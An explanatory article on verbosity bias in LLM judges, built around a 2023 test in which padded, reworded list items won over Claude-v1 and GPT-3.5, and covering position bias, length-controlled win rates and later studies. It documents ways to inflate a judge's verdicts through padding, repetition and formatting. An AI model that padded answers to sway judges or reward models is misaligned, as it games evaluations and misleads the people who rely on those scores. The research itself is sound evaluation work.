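# Repetitive-list padding and verbosity bias in LLM judges

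## The 2023 experiment: padded lists shown to three judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares other models' answers. It shows verbosity bias, also called length bias, when it prefers a longer answer that is no better than the shorter one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They padded 23 chatbot answers with reworded copies of each answer's own list items, which added no new information, and had three models compare each padded version with the original. Anthropic's Claude-v1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

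### LLM judges and MT-Bench

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. A program cannot mark a travel post about Hawaii right or wrong, and older automatic metrics, which measure overlap with a reference text, help little because good posts can share few words. Multiple-choice benchmarks avoid this problem by testing knowledge, but Zheng and colleagues argued that they miss much of what makes people prefer one chatbot to another.

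Human votes capture that preference directly, but they are expensive. For their own study, the team paid 58 raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, and collected around 3,000 votes. In an accompanying blog post, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023), they described human preference as the gold standard but "notoriously slow and expensive to collect". A model can compare thousands of answers without recruitment or scheduling, and it writes out a reason for each verdict. The same group had already used GPT-4 this way in March 2023 to advertise its own chatbot, in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), with a footnote that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". In the later paper, they tried to find out how far such verdicts deserve trust. The practice has since spread well beyond research. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and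 Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments in commercial systems.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench question set, which has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. In one example, a chatbot writes a post about Hawaii, then must rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

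The padding test used pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees one question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The main alternative is to have the judge score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many chatbots to rank, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots, but it can miss small differences between two answers.

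Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for this format instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must give a short explanation before its verdict. The prompt also warns against favouring an answer because of its position or the assistant's name, and it addresses length directly: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

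The prompt's request for depth and detail conflicts with its warning about length, because depth and detail usually take more words, and a judge that rewards them will often reward length as well. The prompt also doesn't explain how to treat text that looks like detail but repeats earlier content. Such warnings may have little effect anyway. In a separate test of whether answer order affected verdicts, the team tried a shorter prompt that omitted instructions such as the warning about position and the request for an explanation. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 62.5% of the time with the short prompt and 65.0% with the full one. The figures were 22.5% and 23.8% for Claude-v1, while GPT-3.5 showed a larger difference, 38.8% against 46.2%. The team didn't run this comparison for the warning about length.

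### How the padding test worked

Zheng and colleagues called their procedure a "repetitive list" attack. They selected 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They told GPT-4 to reword the list items without adding new information, then inserted the reworded items before the originals. A list of five items became a list of ten, in which the first five paraphrased the last five. They left the rest of the answer unchanged.

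Each judge then compared the padded answer with the original. The team counted a failure only when the judge declared the padded answer better, so a tie or a preference for the original counted as a pass. This standard is lenient, since a judge that always declared a tie would have a perfect record without detecting any padding. The published failure rates do not separate GPT-4's ties from its verdicts for the original.

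The paper prints one of the 23 pairs in full. The question asks what the central dogma of molecular biology is, what processes it involves and who named it. The original answer explains that DNA is transcribed into RNA and RNA is translated into proteins, then defines each process in a one-line list item, and finally says Francis Crick coined the term in 1958. The padded version adds two items before the list, "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased", which restate the original definitions in different words. This adds about 25 words to an answer of roughly 115. The original was already somewhat repetitive, because its opening paragraph describes both processes before the list does.

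GPT-3.5 chose the padded answer as "more detailed and accurate" and counted "the rephrased definitions of transcription and translation" in its favour. Claude-v1 also chose the padded answer, crediting it with elaborating on the two processes. Its other reason, that the padded answer also mentions who coined the term, was wrong because both answers contain that sentence word for word. GPT-4 preferred the original because it was more concise and the padded version had "a minor redundancy".

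### What 23 answers can support

The published failure rates are 91.3% for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 (21 of 23 answers each) and 8.7% for GPT-4 (2 of 23). A sample of 23 answers is too small to justify the precision of those decimals. The exact 95% interval, the range of underlying failure rates reasonably compatible with a count, is about 72% to 99% for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 and about 1% to 28% for GPT-4. The identical scores of Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 therefore do not show that they were equally vulnerable.

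The gap between GPT-4 and the other two judges is much less likely to be due to chance. All three compared the same 23 pairs, so Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in at least 19 pairs where GPT-4 did not. Even in the case least favourable to GPT-4, where the two judges never failed on the same answer, two equally vulnerable judges would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 2 less than once in 10,000 trials.

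These calculations account only for sampling error. They assume the 23 answers are a random sample of answers with numbered lists, which may not hold because several could be from different chatbots answering the same question. They also don't apply to other kinds of padding, such as a wordy introduction or a closing summary.

### The order of the two answers

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It matters here because Zheng and colleagues do not report whether they showed each padded pair in both orders, and in the one pair they print, the padded answer comes first.

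The same three judges also showed position bias. Each judge compared two GPT-3.5 answers to each of the 80 first-turn questions, similar in quality but worded differently, then compared them again with the order swapped. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%.

| Judge | Padded answer preferred | Exact 95% interval | Order test: same verdict both ways | Order test: first position favoured |
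|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 72–99% | 23.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 72–99% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 1–28% | 65.0% | 30.0% |

If the padded answer always came first, the order test suggests that Claude-v1 would pick it about 75% of the time because of position alone. It would also pick it in up to half of the cases where its verdict did not depend on order, bringing the total to as much as 87% without any verbosity bias. The observed rate was 91%. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives up to 73%, near the bottom of its interval. If the padded answer came second, Claude-v1's 21 failures out of 23 would be very strong evidence that the padding itself determined its choices, because it never favoured the second position in the order test. The order matters less for interpreting GPT-4's result. If the padded answer came first, GPT-4's bias towards the first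 position would have favoured it, yet GPT-4 chose it only twice.

The assistants' names also complicate the results. When the team renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's preference for the first position largely disappeared, and they concluded that the model had partly been favouring the label "Assistant A". The padded answer in the printed example also has that label.

GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 justified their verdicts by citing the detail in the padded answer, but a judge can give that reason even when its verdict depends on the order of the answers. In the paper's example of position bias, a question about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called the first answer more detailed, then called the other one more detailed after the two were swapped.

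Zheng and colleagues ran one check, giving the judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always declared a tie. This rules out a judge that picks the first answer whatever it contains, but it is weak evidence against position bias between a padded answer and its original, which differ visibly but are close in quality. The team found position bias to be worst on close pairs. Verdicts on GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B were consistent in 98.8% of cases, compared with 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1. Consistency was also low on science questions, the category that includes the central dogma, at 44%, compared with 86% on maths and coding.

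Showing all 23 pairs in both orders would have been a stronger control. The paper describes this procedure, which counts a win only if a judge prefers the same answer both times, but it introduces the rule after the padding test and applies it to "the following experiments". The authors mention swapping the answers in a small test of maths grading, but not for the padded lists. If they did apply the rule to the padded lists, the 21 failures are much stronger evidence of bias than they look, because any verdict that flipped with the order would have counted as a tie and so as a pass.

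Researchers can no longer rerun the test on the same judges through the companies' own services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, and in March 2026 it shut down the GPT-4 version that produced the paper's printed examples. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the whole Claude 1 series as retired in November 2024.

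Position bias persists in newer judges. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on MT-Bench and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. They report that in earlier work, including Shi, Ma and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* (2025), 25% to 50% of verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Verdicts that flip are also less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on questions with known correct answers. The first verdict was right on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping made no difference and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did, which is about chance.

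### The rewording and the missing human votes

The word "rephrased" in the printed example looks like a leftover from the instruction to GPT-4. Whether it also appeared in the other 22 answers is unknown. Where it did appear, it made the repetition easier to detect than natural padding would be, which may partly explain GPT-4's low failure rate. It also makes the other two judges' results look worse, because in the example both used some form of the word in their explanations and still preferred the padded answer.

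GPT-4 both wrote the padding and served as one of the judges. Elsewhere in the paper, Zheng and colleagues looked for signs that judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, but the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias. Such favouritism would have raised GPT-4's failures, so it cannot explain why there were only two. It is harder to rule out that GPT-4 was unusually good at spotting redundancy it had produced itself, in which case it would have failed more often on padding by another writer.

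Only models judged the padded pairs; no humans did. Counting a verdict for the padded answer as a failure assumes that the padded answer is no better, which depends on GPT-4 having followed its instruction to add nothing. This assumption clearly holds in the central-dogma example. In another answer, a reworded item might have been clearer than the original or added a fact, and a preference for the longer version would then be partly deserved. A few such cases could not turn 21 failures into a good result, but they could account for GPT-4's two failures. Human votes would also have shown how many people, if any, prefer the padded version. Without that baseline, it is hard to judge how unusual the models' preference was.

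### Remedies, and agreement with human experts

The paper proposes swapping the order of the answers to address position bias, and reports that showing GPT-4 three worked examples of good judgments raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. In maths, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, but this fell to 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and then graded with its own solution as a reference. The paper offers no remedy for verbosity bias beyond the sentence about length already in the prompt.

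The paper nonetheless endorses GPT-4 as a judge because it agreed with human experts. Among first-turn votes, excluding ties, GPT-4 and an expert picked the same answer 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This does not make GPT-4 a better judge than the experts, because a judge that sides with the majority can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If three experts vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts. A single expert agreed with the majority of experts in 90% of decisive votes, and the paper treats that kind of figure as the ceiling for GPT-4.

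Chance also inflates agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With ties included, GPT-4 and the experts agreed on 66% of votes, compared with 33% for random verdicts, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. Norman and colleagues found nearly the same figure for newer models, with a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench.

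Claude-v1's results give a stronger reason not to take 85% agreement with experts as evidence that a judge resists padding. Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, yet it matched GPT-4's 85% agreement with the experts on decisive votes, the paper's headline measure. It had fewer decisive votes, 648 against GPT-4's 859, because the team counted every verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie. The measure comes from ordinary pairs of answers by different chatbots. The longer answer in such a pair may well contain more of what the user wanted, so a judge that simply favours length can agree with the experts for the wrong reason.

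## Separating length from quality

A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be picking the better one, and length and quality are hard to separate on MT-Bench. In *INSPECTORRAGET*, Fadnis, Patel and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the votes that Zheng and colleagues had released. Answer length correlated strongly with win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, whether GPT-4 or human experts were judging. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually wrote the longer answer and won, while the weaker LLaMA and Alpaca rarely wrote the longer one and usually lost. Since the more capable chatbots also wrote more, a judge that ignored length could have produced much the same correlation.

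### Natural pairs and altered pairs

Researchers test for length bias in two main ways. One is to compare answers that happen to differ in length, such as those from two chatbots. This shows how a judge behaves on ordinary material, but a preference for the longer answer proves little without an independent measure of quality. The other is to lengthen a single answer without changing its information, as in the repetitive-list test. A preference for the longer version is then hard to justify, but chatbots seldom repeat a whole list in other words, so the result gives little idea of how often length decides the verdict on ordinary answers.

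*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, tested for length bias using natural pairs of answers that human raters had scored as ties. In each pair, one transcript was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the other. Every judge tended to choose the longer answer. The ties are reasonable evidence that the answers were equally good, although two answers can also tie because they have different strengths. The bias left the ranking of systems largely intact because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias did not favour particular systems.

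### Measuring bias against human choices

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, first studied answers whose lengths varied naturally. They had the small chatbot Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including the Hawaii travel post. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a draw. When the difference in word count was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers conceded that this did not establish bias, because they had no ground truth for quality and Vicuna's longer answers might have been more helpful.

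They therefore turned to human choices as the standard. When a model replaces human raters in training, they argued, it only needs to choose as the humans would, whether or not the humans are right. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of conversations with an assistant, and defined verbosity bias as a difference between two error rates:

bias = P(judge disagrees with human | human chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees with human | human chose the longer)

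A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and one that always picks the shorter scores −1. A judge whose agreement with humans does not depend on length scores 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The two models differed far less here than on padded lists, so GPT-4's resistance to repeated list items was a poor guide to how it handles length in general.

Errors by human raters can inflate this measure. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 70% of pairs and the raters choose wrongly 20% of the time, whatever the length. A judge that is always right would disagree with the raters in 37% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 10% of those where they chose the longer one. Its measured bias would be 0.27, even though it has no preference for length. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 may come from rater error. GPT-3.5's higher score is harder to explain this way,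 because random mistakes by the judge pull the figure towards zero.

Saito and colleagues also pointed out that the measure treats an answer that is barely longer the same as one that is several times longer, so opposite tendencies at different length gaps can cancel out. They recommended plotting agreement against the length difference as well as reporting the single figure. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) still uses the measure to compute length bias, but takes the difference in accuracy instead of error.

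### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, tried to explain why length and win rate go together. They published a later version as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025). They split the quality a judge perceives into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. The 2024 version gives the relation as:

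Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) × H(z|x)

Here x is the instruction, z is the answer, Q is the answer's perceived quality, D is its desirability, and H is its information mass. The researchers represent H by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the instruction.

They tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo served as both baseline and judge, so its standard answers score 50% by definition. One set of experiments varied desirability while keeping length roughly constant. Answers written to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic scored well below 50%, as did answers full of unrelated detail, so GPT-4 Turbo was not judging by length alone. In another set, which varied the amount of information, answers to a prompt asking for brevity won 16.0% of comparisons,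 and answers to a prompt asking for thorough detail won 65.8%.

The team also had GPT-4 Turbo write answers within fixed word ranges. The win rate rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words. Entropy rose throughout, but only by about a quarter while length grew sixfold. Hu and colleagues attributed the final drop to lower desirability, since very long answers can lose consistency. That is plausible, but without a separate measure of desirability, the same explanation could fit any unexpected fall in win rate.

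If information mass is entropy, repeating an answer should not help it win. A second copy of a text is fully predictable from the first, so H stays the same, while D stays the same, or falls because the answer reads worse. Hu and colleagues tested this by joining three copies of each GPT-4 Turbo answer. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the tripled answers won less than half the time, and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave consistent results. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B as judge, however, their win rate rose markedly.

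Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 had also rewarded repetition in the padded lists of 2023. The comparison is not exact, because those lists contained paraphrases, which add a little entropy in wording but no facts. Even so, the decomposition seems to describe capable judges better than weak ones. Its definitions refer to information "as evaluated by annotators", so one could argue that a weak judge perceives more information in repeated text. The decomposition would then fit every result, but it would no longer predict which judges reward padding.

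### Length-controlled win rates

The creators of AlpacaEval had a practical problem, since developers could raise a model's score by prompting it to write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic[ θ_m − θ_b + φ_m,b · tanh(Δ / sd(Δ)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

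The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in overall strength between model m and baseline b. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between their answers and sd(Δ) is its standard deviation. The function tanh levels off, so that going from long to very long matters less, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model. The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others. To correct for length, the researchers set the second term to zero and average over all instructions:

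length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.2), the length coefficient φ is 1.2, and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 1.2 × tanh(1), or about 0.91. Adding this to −0.2 gives 0.71, which corresponds to a win rate of 67%. If the answers are one standard deviation shorter, the total is −1.11 and the win rate is 25%. Without the length term, the win rate is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, in both cases.

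On real data, the correction removed much of this sensitivity. Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose and compared the results with its standard answers. The model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the range narrowed only slightly, from 13.8 percentage points (9.4–23.2%) to 12.2 (21.6–33.8%). Some of the remaining difference may reflect quality, since a concise answer can leave out something the user needed.

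Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07), and it fits the idea that some developers had tuned their models to score well with a judge that favored longer answers more than the voters did.

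The formula has no term for content, so two of a model's answers that each exceed the baseline by 200 words get the same adjustment, even if one adds a useful example and the other repeats itself. If a model writes more on the questions where it has more to contribute, the regression can attribute that advantage to length and remove it. The correction can also reward brevity too much. In an adversarial test, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for strong ones about as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

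Hu and colleagues found a more ordinary case of overcorrection. They asked 25 people in the technology industry to evaluate GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three prompts against its standard answers, and compared their votes with the judge's.

| Prompt for GPT-4 Turbo | Human win rate | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
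| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was within about 5 points of the human votes each time, while the corrected figures were 7 to 24 points away and reversed the order of the two longer versions. This is compatible with the correction's better match with Chatbot Arena, which concerned the ranking of many different models. Here, one capable model wrote more because the prompt asked for more, and the extra text probably contained things the raters wanted. Hu and colleagues instead proposed comparing each answer with a baseline answer whose length falls in the same 200-word range. Under that rule, judge and human win rates differed by less than 1.2 points for all three prompts.

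Leaderboards now apply the same kind of correction to human votes. An early version appeared in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which used the ratio of two summaries' lengths to estimate how people would vote if the lengths were equal. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and some formatting features to the regression behind that site's rankings, and found that length was the dominant style factor. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025, and uses the same method for its own human evaluation.

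### Human raters also favour longer answers

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma et al., 2024) collected human and GPT-4 verdicts on the same 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages, with three people rating each pair. Both humans and GPT-4 slightly favoured the longer answer, humans a little more so. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 preferred the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened for larger differences, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish. *Cheems* (2025) found a similar pattern in Chinese. People and GPT-4o favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but people preferred the shorter one when the difference was very large.

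Other comparisons found that LLM judges favour length more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, measured a length preference of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in people, and Saito and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4. Which group favours length more seems to depend on the language, the task and the raters.

These are all natural pairs, so people may have preferred the longer answers partly because they were better. In Huang and colleagues' evaluation, the longer answer won 72% of decisive human votes. After the regression adjusted for which model wrote each answer and how it was formatted, the length coefficient in the first round was 0.169, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, which includes zero. In the second round it was 0.394, and the interval excluded zero. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed a much larger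 set of about 127,000 French votes. After similar adjustments, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%. They cautioned that a longer answer may also be more complete.

If human preference is the standard, a judge should favour length as much as people do, and setting the length term to zero can move its verdicts away from human ones, as in the table above. If the standard is accuracy or usefulness, the human votes may need correcting too, but nobody knows how much of people's preference for length is deserved. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better than the raw ones. They recommend publishing both.

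Researchers can lengthen the answers to some questions without changing how correct those answers are. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics problems for this reason to test reward models, which score answers so that another model can be trained towards higher scores. It requires that extra words alone never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, but allows length to affect scores in other cases.

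## Whether newer judges still reward padding

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the repetitive-list test on current judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used the closest design in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, testing seven LLM judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and five models from 2026. They used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded the less clear answer in one test and the clearer answer in another. This separates judges that reward padding, which go wrong only when the less clear answer is padded, from judges that dislike it, which go wrong only when the clearer answer is padded. They also sent each original pair twice to subtract the changes of verdict that occur without padding. Their main subject was typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text.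 The abstract lists emotional tone, answer order, alleged majorities and famous model names among the cues that swayed these models, but does not mention padding.

Other researchers have published figures on how length affects newer judges, using designs that differ more from the original. Some of their results seem to contradict each other.

### Answers expanded without new facts

Soumik (2026), in a paper that shares the main title *Judging the Judges* with Shi and colleagues' study of position bias, built pairs from 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question and an expanded version, which was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. The right verdict was therefore a tie. Five judges compared each pair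 in a single order, and their preference can be written as a signed score:

score = share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer − share where it preferred the shorter

Like Saito and colleagues' measure, the score runs from −1 to +1. In the current version of the paper, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Without ties, +0.44 would mean 36 verdicts for the longer answer and 14 for the shorter. With 50 pairs, sampling error can move a score by up to 0.28 in either direction, so only the scores for Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ clearly from zero.

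A judge might prefer the longer version because it treats elaboration as completeness or because it favours length regardless of content. To help separate these explanations, Soumik added 25 pairs that compared a full answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. A judge that only counted words would do the same, so the control is informative only alongside the expansion scores. It rules out a judge that ignores both length and completeness, and shows that a low expansion score does not come from a general bias against long answers. The full answer always came first, which makes the control somewhat easier to pass.

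The first version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion about expansion, that all five judges preferred the shorter answer. It subtracted the share of verdicts for answer B from the share for answer A, as if A were always longer, but A was longer in 34 pairs and shorter in 16. The revision scored verdicts by which answer was actually longer, and three of the five scores changed sign.

This corrected only the arithmetic. Soumik explains in the appendix that some of the "expansions" came out shorter than the answers they were meant to expand, and that the 16 reversed pairs stayed in the data. On that account, the longer answer in those pairs is the original, and a judge that chose it wasn't rewarding padding. It was rejecting a failed expansion, which may have been cut off or otherwise defective.

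We can use the two published scores to calculate the results for each kind of pair separately. Let x be the number of verdicts for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter in the 34 pairs, and let y be the same difference in the other 16. The revised score is (x + y)/50, and the first was (x − y)/50. For Llama, x + y = 22 and x − y = −10, so x = 6 and y = 16.

| Judge | First version, by slot | Revision, by length | 34 real expansions | 16 failed expansions |
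|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | +0.94 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | +1.00 |

The last two columns assume that both versions scored the same verdicts. Some other figures changed slightly between versions, so a few verdicts may differ. But y cannot exceed 16, and it is exactly 16 for three judges, which would be a strange coincidence if the verdicts were unrelated. If the assumption holds, almost all of the apparent verbosity bias comes from the failed expansions. On the 34 real expansions, no judge clearly preferred the padded answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly preferred the original. Soumik has released the individual verdicts, so anyone can check this.

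The prompt also affected the scores. When Soumik prompted the judges to reason step by step before their verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. Reasoning may have made them favor elaboration more, or it may have made them better at rejecting the failed expansions, since GPT-4o had the most room to improve on those.

No people judged these pairs. A 64-word answer can be too brief, and some elaboration may help the reader even when it adds no facts, so a mild preference for the longer version is less clearly a mistake here than in the repetitive-list test.

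### Layout and position in the same dataset

The same five judges reacted more strongly to layout. Formatting bias, also called style bias, is a judge's preference for one layout over another when the content is the same. Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. The first version of the study always showed the Markdown answer first and reported scores of 0.76 to 0.92 in its favour. The revision also tested the reverse order, and the scores averaged over both orders were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

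Layout can make an answer easier to read, so part of this preference could be justified. The preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 showed none. To compare the judges with people, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between them and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

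Position bias was at most 0.04 when the two answers were identical. Like the identical pairs in the 2023 study, this is weak evidence about answers that differ. Soumik also tried showing each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts disagreed. On MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes from 63.5% to 68.2%. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Ties are always wrong on such pairs, so the rule discards correct verdicts.

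### Repeated sentences and stock phrases

Repetition is closer to the 2023 padding than elaboration is. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) appended repeated sentences to ten reference answers in each of four languages. The judge, a compressed version of Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B, saw each pair in both orders and at two levels of padding, which gave 40 judgements per language. It preferred the padded answer in 3 judgements in English (7.5%), 7 each in Arabic and Swahili (17.5%), and 10 in Hindi (25%).

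These 40 judgements contain less information than 40 independent ones would, because they all come from the same ten answers. The two levels of padding also appear to be the same. The published formula adds ⌈s × (0.5 + s)⌉ sentences, where s is the level and the brackets mean rounding up. At s = 0.3 the product is 0.24 and at s = 0.6 it is 0.66, so both add one sentence. The difference between English and Hindi could therefore be due to just two or three answers.

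A sentence repeated word for word is also easier to spot than a reworded one. Qwen2.5-7B was tested on one exact repeat at the end, whereas the 2023 test used a paraphrased list. Its low English failure rate is encouraging for such a small model, but does not show that it would pass the 2023 test. KC's measure, like the 2023 test, counts a tie as a pass.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded LLMBar answers with a fixed, generic string of text, which was even easier to recognise, and compared judges of different sizes and releases. They measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for models in the M2 series from the Chinese company MiniMax.

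They do not define the figure in detail, but they discuss their bias results as flip rates, which suggests that it is the share of verdicts that changed when the string was added. If so, padding changed more of the smallest judge's verdicts than swapping the answers did, which changed 32%. For the MiniMax models, the two effects were about equal, with swapping changing 12% to 15% of verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46% of the original pairs, slightly worse than guessing, so its verdicts had little basis and almost any change to the text might have altered them. A flip rate also doesn't measure whether the padding helped or hurt the answer that contained it.

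### Length and verdicts on ordinary pairs

Norman and colleagues tested the most judges and report the lowest figures. For each of 21 models, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that verbosity bias has become much smaller since 2023 and recommended that people who validate judges stop emphasizing it under standard pairwise prompts, but cautioned that they had tested only one prompt.

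These answer pairs were not deliberately padded, so the correlations do not test padding. Few MT-Bench answers contain a reworded list, so a judge with a low correlation could still favor answers padded with one.

The reported correlations are also surprisingly low for judges that agree with people. Fadnis and colleagues found that both human experts and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers on MT-Bench, and the 21 judges matched 79% to 85% of decisive human votes. Suppose the experts chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge matched 85% of their votes, with mistakes unrelated to length. The judge would choose the longer answer in 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57% of pairs. Coding each pair only as "A longer" or "B longer" would give a correlation of about 0.14, more than ten times the highest reported value.

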